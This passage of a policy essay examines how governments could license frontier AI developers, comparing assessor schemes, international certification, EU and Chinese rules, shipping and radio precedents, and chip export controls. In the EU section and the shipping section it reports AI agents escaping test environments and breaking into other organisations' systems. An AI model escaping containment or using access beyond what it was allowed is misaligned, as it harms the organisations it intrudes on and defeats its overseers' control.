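A government that wanted a stronger system would need legal power to make developers hire assessors, to assign and pay the assessors, and to stop any model an assessor found dangerous. It would also need a small technical staff of its own to repeat some of the assessments. That staff could be much smaller than a full licensing agency's because it would examine only a sample, but its members would have to be at least as skilled as the assessors they were checking. Clark and Hadfield are right that governments have trouble finding such people,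 and under their design a government would need fewer of them but still some.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses the assessors. An administration that disliked a developer could pressure that developer's assessor, which would depend on the official for its whole business. Ball's commission would be harder to misuse in this way because Congress and the president would each appoint some of its members.

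Ball designed his plan so that a single state could serve as the licensing authority, with private bodies that work across state lines. But if several states licensed assessors and each accepted the others' licences, a weak assessor could get its licence from the least demanding state and work in all of them. Developers could then hire that assessor instead of looking for a lenient licensor themselves.

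## Licensing across borders

No world body licenses AI developers. One country can still pressure foreign developers by closing its own market to them, or several countries can agree on whose licences to accept. Ships, airlines and radio stations have operated for decades without a world licensing body, with mixed results.

### Certifying countries instead of developers

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. The scheme would work in five steps.

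1. A group of governments agrees on minimum safety standards and sets up the IAIO to maintain them.
2. Each government passes a licensing law that meets the standards and appoints a regulator.
3. The IAIO checks the country's law and whether the regulator can enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them AI chips and other inputs.
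5. If a certified country stops enforcing its law, it loses its certificate and faces the same bans.

The national law might require separate licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The suggested threshold for models is a hundredth of the one in the three American state laws, so a government adopting the plan today would probably raise it.

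Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory could learn its training methods and pass them to a rival. Under their plan, only the home country's regulator would inspect laboratories, although a small country could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf. But the IAIO would then know least about the most important laboratories, and would have to trust regulators who may want their own country's companies to win.

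The plan is modeled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but cannot ground an aircraft. But the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. Governments could enforce AI standards in the same way through their own trade laws, so the plan would not need a treaty, as Harack (2024) notes in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*.

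The record of similar schemes is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain some of that improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

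### Which countries could defeat it

Certification would help small countries by pooling their markets. In the earlier example, a country with 1 per cent of the large laboratory's $20 billion in markets and inputs could only just make a $200 million licence worth taking. Ten such countries acting together could threaten the laboratory with a loss of $2 billion. Certification would also put pressure on governments. If a country lost its certificate, its car makers and banks might lose foreign customers for using local AI, so they would have good reason to lobby for stricter regulation.

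But trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so if each member could choose whether to restrict trade, each might leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which a country must write the bans into its law before it can get a certificate. A politician who wanted to trade with an uncertified country would then have to change the law and risk losing the certificate. This version would be harder to launch, and they admit that it could collapse if a few key markets left.

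The United States is the most obvious country that could defeat the plan. American companies train most of the leading models, so if it stayed out, the members would have to either deny those models to their own businesses and hospitals or exempt the country whose developers matter most. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the scheme could begin with just a few major players. That is plausible if the United States is one of them. But President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

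China could also defeat it through open-weight models. Its developers publish many of them, and customs officers cannot stop a file that people have already downloaded. Export limits on chips would put more pressure on uncertified countries, but only if the few countries that supply chips and chip-making machines all applied them.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce on ordinary goods. An inspector testing a car's brakes cannot tell whether an engineer designed them with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. The ban would probably work best against cloud services and large companies that keep records of the software they use.

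Their plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exceptions recur in national AI rules. A government that wanted to shield a laboratory from the IAIO might therefore move the laboratory's work into a defence programme.

### What the European Union has done with its market

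The European Union already makes access to its market conditional, without certifying any country's regulators. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations but do not need approval before releasing it, so the Act in effect requires registration, backed by a power to remove a model later.

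That power should be enough to influence a large developer. If Europe accounted for 15 per cent of the laboratory's $20 billion, losing the market would cost it $3 billion, fifteen times as much as the licence in the example.

The Commission has so far used its powers mainly to request information. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

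In the autumn the European Commission put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. One victim was Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

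These incidents show two limits of relying on market access. First, the Commission knows only part of what happens in a foreign laboratory. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

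The other limit is in the Act itself, which largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's argument that the rules still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, a developer could run dangerous experiments abroad without breaking European law.

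Certification would deal with both problems better, because a regulator in the developer's own country would license the training and could inspect the laboratory. The European approach, however, does not need the American government's agreement. It may still provoke retaliation, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### China's filing and approval rules

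China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment before launch and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

China's filing procedure (*bei'an*) works as a licence for large public chatbots, despite its name. Regional officials test the service and pass the application to Beijing, and the provider generally waits for acceptance before launching. Companies that build a product on an accepted model usually go through a simpler registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

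The tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers. Technical guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that threatens state power or contradicts "core socialist values". A provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Passing shows that a chatbot usually avoids forbidden content, but gives little evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

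The measures also exempt research and internal use, as long as the developer does not offer the service to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally or sell it only abroad without going through this procedure. The European rules have a similar gap. The measures still reach foreign services, because the regulator can ask other agencies to block those that break Chinese rules.

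### Ships and flags of convenience

Shipowners have been choosing their regulators for about a century. International law lets each country decide which ships may fly its flag and makes it responsible for the safety of the ships it registers. Panama and later Liberia opened their registers to foreign owners and competed on low taxes and light rules. Critics call the flags of such countries flags of convenience. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia without going there, and a company in Virginia runs the Liberian register. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage.

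Ship registration resembles a one-approval rule, because registering in one country lets a ship trade almost anywhere. That country earns the fees, while other countries may suffer any damage. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil on the French coast.

European maritime authorities responded in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum on port state control. Inspectors board foreign ships in each port and check them against international safety conventions. They detain a ship with serious faults until the owner fixes them, and they can ban repeat offenders. They also share their findings, so an owner cannot escape a bad record by sending the ship to another member country.

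The authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags based on how often inspectors have detained their ships. Since 2011 the riskiest ships have been due for inspection about every six months and the safest every two or three years. An owner therefore saves time and money by choosing a flag with a good record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have usually been on the white list, while Comoros, Togo and Cameroon have been on the black list. An open register can evidently maintain decent standards if other countries inspect its ships and its customers lose time and money when its record is poor.

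Detentions have become less common, which suggests an improvement. About 9 per cent of inspections under the Paris Memorandum led to a detention in 2001 and about 3 per cent in 2019, though the rate has since risen to around 4 per cent. These figures do not measure the safety of the world's fleet, because inspectors concentrate on ships they suspect, and the 2011 rules changed how they select ships. The figures also omit ships that avoid the ports where these inspections take place. Since 2022 many old tankers carrying sanctioned oil have avoided strict ports, and some have falsely claimed the flags of countries that never registered them.

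A country that imports AI could inspect a foreign model before letting its developer sell it there, much as port states inspect foreign ships. This would work best for a company that wants customers in many countries, provided regulators share their findings. But while a ship has to enter port to deliver its cargo, a developer can publish an open-weight model without dealing with any importing country. A model can also break into a foreign computer during training, as OpenAI's prototype did in Australia. Inspectors also need access to more than a model's answers, and the developer or its government may refuse to grant it.

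### Radio frequencies and enforcement at home

Radio coordination depends even more on national governments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, maintains a treaty that divides frequencies among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. Governments revise the treaty at conferences every three or four years. They also coordinate stations near their borders and record frequencies in an international register, which helps settle which station has the better claim to protection from interference.

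The treaty requires anyone who operates a transmitter to have a licence from a government. But the ITU does not issue those licences and cannot fine a station or seize its equipment. If an Italian station drowns out a Slovenian one, Slovenia can complain to Italy and then to the ITU, but only Italy can switch the station off.

Slovenia has had this problem for decades. Many Italian FM stations began broadcasting when Italy had no working licensing law, and some interfered with broadcasters in Slovenia, Croatia and other neighbouring countries. The ITU's board has repeatedly urged Italy to act, but some interference has continued into the 2020s. Closing the stations would anger Italian owners and listeners and mostly benefit people who cannot vote in Italy.

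Most governments keep their promises about broadcast interference, partly because a country that lets its stations spoil foreign reception may have its own spoiled in return. A government that hosts a careless AI laboratory faces less risk of retaliation. It keeps the jobs and tax revenue, and a neighbour that suffers a cyberattack has no equally simple way to respond.

### The US–China AI dialogue

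The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control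 AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the leaders agreed on guardrails, which neither of the other two accounts mentions.

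| Subject | Announced by December 2026 | Enforceable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI | Regular talks | None announced |
| Serious incidents | A direct communication channel | No announced penalty for staying silent |
| Testing before release | An American expectation of sharing methods | No announced common test or duty to use one |
| Military use | An understanding, as Bessent describes it | No announced inspections |
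| Licensing developers | Nothing | None |

The talks could be useful. If one government warned the other that a model had escaped, companies in both countries could protect their systems sooner. Shared testing methods might eventually become the minimum standards that certification needs. But neither government has agreed to license its developers or accept the other's inspectors, and they still disagree about American limits on chip exports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

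### Recognising another country's licence

If several countries licensed AI developers, each would have to decide whether to accept the others' licences. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give each participating country its own regulator, which would issue separate licences for training models, running large data centres and building applications on licensed models. The proposal does not address whether a licence from one country would be valid in another. If licences were valid only in the country that issued them, a company might need twenty to offer the same application in twenty countries.

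Recognising foreign licences raises standards when the foreign regulator is better than the country's own would be. Suppose a small country has no one who can test a frontier model and would approve 60 per cent of dangerous applicants. If it instead accepts only licences from a foreign regulator that approves 10 per cent of them, it is safer and saves the cost of testing.

Recognition lowers standards when a country has to accept licences from regulators it cannot check. In 2012, for example, EU rules let a medical device manufacturer choose an approval body in any member state and use its certificate to sell across the European market. That year, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had already withdrawn as unsafe, and found approval bodies willing to pass it. The EU later tightened its supervision of these bodies.

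Aviation offers a safer arrangement. Trager and colleagues quote a Chinese law that recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Countries can also act alone when they lose confidence in another country's safety. After an airliner flying from Sharm el-Sheikh to Russia crashed in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort without waiting for an international decision. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, because a government that hosts a valuable laboratory may be slow to admit its licence was a mistake.

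Countries currently have very little to recognise in one another's AI licensing. The United States has no statutory AI licence, and the White House does not publish the results of its reviews, so a foreign government cannot tell what checks a model has passed. China's approval mainly covers the content of a model's answers, and the EU does not approve general-purpose models before release. Governments could begin by accepting one another's results on a few agreed tests while keeping the right to repeat those tests.

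## AI developers who hold no licence

Even if governments agreed on whose licences to accept, some developers would hold none. Some would be breaking the law, but others would be doing things that need no permission. Five situations are worth separating, because a measure that works in one can be useless in another.

### Five ways to avoid a licence

A large company that openly refuses to apply for a licence is the easiest unlicensed developer to deal with. Suppose the law required Alder, the imagined laboratory, to have a licence before it trained its next model, and Alder went ahead without one. The regulator would know where Alder's offices and data centres were, and could act against the company, its executives and its suppliers. Alder's best defence would be a lawsuit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that equal protection claims would pose little difficulty for the government,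 but warns that the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If Alder lost after launching the model as an online service, a judge could still order it to switch the model off, but no order could recall the model if Alder had published its parameters.

A developer below the licensing threshold can lawfully operate without a licence and has no duty to tell anyone what it is doing. The regulator may therefore first learn of a model when it is released, and can punish the developer only under general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence. The legislature can lower the threshold for future models, but this does not remove copies already in circulation. Brookings objected to Sam Altman's proposal on similar grounds, calling licensing especially insufficient if it covers only efforts above a certain scale.

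If a developer is based abroad, the regulator can examine the finished model but usually not the laboratory. It can penalise the developer's local subsidiary, its local customers and any domestic company that sells it chips. After the model is released, the regulator can block an online service but not every download. The developer may even hold a valid licence from a lenient home government.

Other developers train a powerful model and use it only inside the company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot test such a model, and it has no customers who might complain. The regulator may still learn something from chip purchases, electricity use and employees who come forward. It can punish a company within its territory only if the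 law covers training or internal use, which the Chinese and European rules largely do not. There is no release to reverse, but somebody could steal the parameters, or the model could break into other people's computers during training.

The hardest case is someone who modifies another developer's open-weight model. The expensive training is already done, and modifying the model takes far less computing power, so a regulator that monitors only large training runs would not detect it. The regulator can punish the person responsible if it can identify them, and it can order websites to stop hosting the modified version. The original developer may have had a licence and followed its terms. It is also unclear whether a modified model needs a new licence. The last dependable opportunity to control these models is when the original developer decides whether to release the weights.

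### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. The first half of their argument concerns feasibility and has five steps.

1. Malicious developers will ignore a licensing law, so the government has to find unlicensed training and stop it.
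2. The proposed way to find it is to make data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing power.
3. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to any given standard.
4. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, because several developers of open models share their code and training methods.
5. The government would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller customers all over the world, which would take "increasingly draconian" surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

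They conclude that licensing could delay the spread of any given capability by a few years at most. After that, so many people could afford to train a model with that capability that no one could police them.

Their evidence for the third step was that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. At the rental prices they quote, it would have cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Bulk customers usually pay less, and many companies could afford even the higher figure.

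They considered the narrower proposal to license only the most powerful models and allowed that it might be more feasible. But they thought enforcing it would still require giving governments extraordinary powers, unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would make AI more dangerous even if governments could enforce it. Only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models, and thousands of applications would depend on them. A security flaw in one model would affect every application built on it. A job applicant could be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same screening tool. A few companies would decide what people may discuss with a chatbot. Licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Narayanan and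 Kapoor would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and examine advanced models.

The claim that nobody can enforce licensing is hard to reconcile with the claim that licensing would leave the market to a handful of companies. Both could be partly true if a law discouraged honest small developers but failed to stop dishonest ones, which would be the worst outcome. How much it discouraged honest developers would depend on the threshold. A law that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would not directly burden a university or a start-up.

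### The reply from scarce hardware

The usual reply is that training a frontier model takes rare and costly chips, so very few developers can do it and a government can watch them all. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make this argument carefully in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and they accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs.

They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

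performance = A(H(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, H converts money into computing operations, and A converts operations into performance. Better chips improve H and better algorithms improve A. These improvements have an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each developer gets better performance for the same money.

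According to the paper, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while better algorithms for recognising images halved the computing power needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both rates applied to a language model that costs $100 million to train today, an equally good model would cost about $8 million in two years and about $600,000 in four. But in two years, $100 million would buy a model as good as one that costs $1.3 billion today. The company with the most money therefore stays ahead and keeps discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

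Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The regulator examines each new capability while only a few companies have it, then prepares everyone else before it spreads. This aim is more modest than keeping the capability scarce, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

Even this aim depends on the leaders staying ahead. Their lead shrinks on tasks where extra performance soon stops mattering, such as reading handwritten digits. They can also lose it by publishing a model's parameters or through industrial espionage. And a brief lead is of little use if the regulator doesn't know what to prepare for.

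### What the evidence shows in 2026

Frontier training has become much more expensive. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling every year, near the bottom of the earlier range. On these figures, no training run has yet passed $1 billion, which Epoch AI had expected to happen by 2027 if the trend continued. Even so, only very rich organisations can pay for frontier runs.

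Developers that follow the leaders don't have to spend as much as they do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A competitor that learns which methods worked can avoid much of that expense.

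The best open models lag the best closed ones by a short time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the leading open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as catching up.

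The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public benchmarks. The index also cannot include models that laboratories keep to themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills, which concern a regulator more than general ability does, at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

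These lags are much shorter than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. They also limit how long a licensor can deliberate. If a licensor took ten months to decide on an application, as the FDA did for the median standard drug in 2018, an open-weight model of similar ability could be available before the decision, unless the licensor's law also covered that model's developer.

Algorithmic efficiency complicates any threshold based on computing power. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

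| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 about six months later, with little more than 1 per cent of the training computation. On these estimates, Kimi K2.5's training was well below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws and below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Even GPT-5, a flagship model from one of the largest developers, was below the American threshold.

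A licensor could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would bring more applicants. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have exceeded even the current threshold of 10^26 operations by 2030. Defining frontier developers by their spending would keep the number of applicants small, but might miss followers like the developer of Kimi K2.5.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right about how fast capabilities spread, but they overestimated how much time licensing could gain. They were less convincing about the frontier, because a developer who ignores the law still needs hundreds of millions of dollars and a very large data centre to train the world's best model. Licensing can probably control who reaches a new capability first, and for now it might give a government about six months' notice of what others will soon be able to do.

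### Control through chips and cloud computing

The reply holds only if someone can deny chips to a developer without a licence. Supplier control means enforcing a rule through the companies that sell what a developer needs. A law could forbid chip makers from selling, and cloud companies from renting, large numbers of advanced chips to an unlicensed developer. The government would then supervise a few suppliers, which keep sales records and have a lot to lose from breaking the law.

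Cloud companies can do more than chip makers to stop unlicensed developers, because a chip maker loses control of its chips once it ships them. A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, but it has to know who the customer really is and whether the customer is working for someone else.

The best available evidence on whether a government can control AI developers through their suppliers comes from United States export rules. These large-scale controls are meant to keep advanced chips from companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. They serve a different purpose from licensing, as they do not depend on whether a company's models are safe and don't limit what an American company can train at home.

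#### Megaspeed

An October 2023 US rule restricted chip exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

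Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. It denies wrongdoing. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, American officials began to investigate in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list and stopped selling to it. The Commerce Department imposed its own restriction 17 months later.

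Lau and colleagues summarise a *New York Times* account that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. The government acted in November 2026, during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

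Nvidia's early decision is encouraging because it shows that a supplier can cut off a customer long before a government finishes its inquiry. But a supplier that earns a lot from a customer has a reason to delay, and Nvidia acted only after officials had started asking for its records.

#### The rule of 16 November

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim rule on renting computing power, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s.

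A company that sells chips to a data centre must now find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule extends to intermediaries that train models for a restricted company.

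According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires a foreign data centre to get permission before it starts providing restricted access on chips it already has. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has an American parent and the parties file monthly reports.

In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the limit corresponds to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Chips running at 40 per cent of that speed would take a little over seven months to perform the operations that Epoch attributes to Kimi K2.5, but more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit would therefore block a frontier training run but not necessarily a run by an efficient developer behind the frontier, though these estimates leave out the experiments that come before a successful run.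 A much lower limit would cover such developers too, but would mean examining many more ordinary customers, which is the growing surveillance Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It also formally repealed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, so American policy now relies even more on hardware controls.

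Enforcement abroad needs other governments' help. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

#### The additions of 23 November

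A week after announcing the rule, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

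One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would "seek all legal avenues", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The official reason for the listing was a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof that a company broke the law. Acting on a risk lets a government stop a shipment in time, but a company can lose its supplies before it can answer the accusation.

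The listing's scope is also in some doubt. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS rejects this reading and says that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful.

These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. If an AI licensor relied on the same controls, diplomats and trade officials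 might decide which unlicensed developers lost access to chips.

The year's record suggests that a government can bring much of the chip trade under its rules, but slowly and selectively. Congress may leave less room for discretion. In late November, members were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on giving China the most advanced chips or remote access to them.

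### Comparing the remedies

Denying supplies is one of several measures a government could use. Each works best against different developers.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Large companies with assets in the country | Foreign or penniless developers |
| Denial of chips and cloud computing | Developers planning a large training run | People who modify an existing model |
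| Exclusion from the market | Companies with paying customers in the country | Internal use and free downloads |
| Amnesty with late registration | Developers who broke the law through ignorance or delay | Developers determined to stay hidden |
| Defence against harms | Attacks that use models already in circulation | Attacks with no good defence |

Fines cost little to impose, but a government may rarely manage to collect them from people with little to lose, as the United States has found with pirate radio operators. Losing its market is usually a much greater threat to a large developer than a fine.

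Denying inputs works before a dangerous model exists, and it hurts even a developer that has no customers and cares little about money. But a developer that already owns enough chips can keep using them for years, and the measure weakens as algorithms improve.

Unlicensed models are harder to exclude from the market when they are free. A government could forbid hospitals and banks to use an unlicensed open-weight model, and most would obey, but criminals would keep their copies. The ban would therefore mainly stop the users least likely to do harm, although it would also deprive the developer of any income from supporting the model.

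Heavier penalties make developers that have already broken the law less willing to apply for a licence, and an amnesty removes this deterrent. In the earlier example, a small developer can buy a licence for $2 million, or go without and face a 5 per cent chance of a $5 million sanction and the loss of $1.75 million in access to chips and customers. Before it breaks the law, the licence is just worth taking. Once it has trained a model illegally, it has to confess to get a licence, which would cost it $7 million in all, while staying hidden has an expected cost of $2 million. If the government raised the sanction to $20 million, confessing would cost $22 million and hiding only $2.75 million. Waiving the sanction for developers that come forward gives them the same choice they had before they broke the law.

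The November rule similarly gives foreign data centres that already served restricted companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which arrangements qualify. BIS is stricter about past conduct. It now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered data centres whose main user was a restricted company, and it has told companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Without a promise of leniency, many may choose not to report and hope to go undetected.

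A good amnesty for unlicensed AI developers would happen once and have a firm deadline, because developers who expected another would have no reason to hurry. It should also require them to disclose which models they have trained and who has copies. Late registration helps the regulator find models to inspect, though it does not make those models safer.

People can defend against harms from AI without knowing who trained a model or where. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Delivering fixes sooner would protect users from such attacks whichever model was used, whereas revoking a licence would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers that already have it.

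Leading developers can help by using their newest models to look for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, defenders have about that long, provided they get prompt access to the best models. Pilz and colleagues caution that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. In those fields, they want governments to prepare ways to restrict dangerous capabilities before they spread.

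Another possibility is to guard the later steps of an attack. Guha and colleagues argue that if open models multiply faster than the laboratories able to make pathogens or the suppliers of the materials, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may be more effective. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whether or not the customer's AI model had a licence.

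## Where the comparison with broadcasting holds and where it fails

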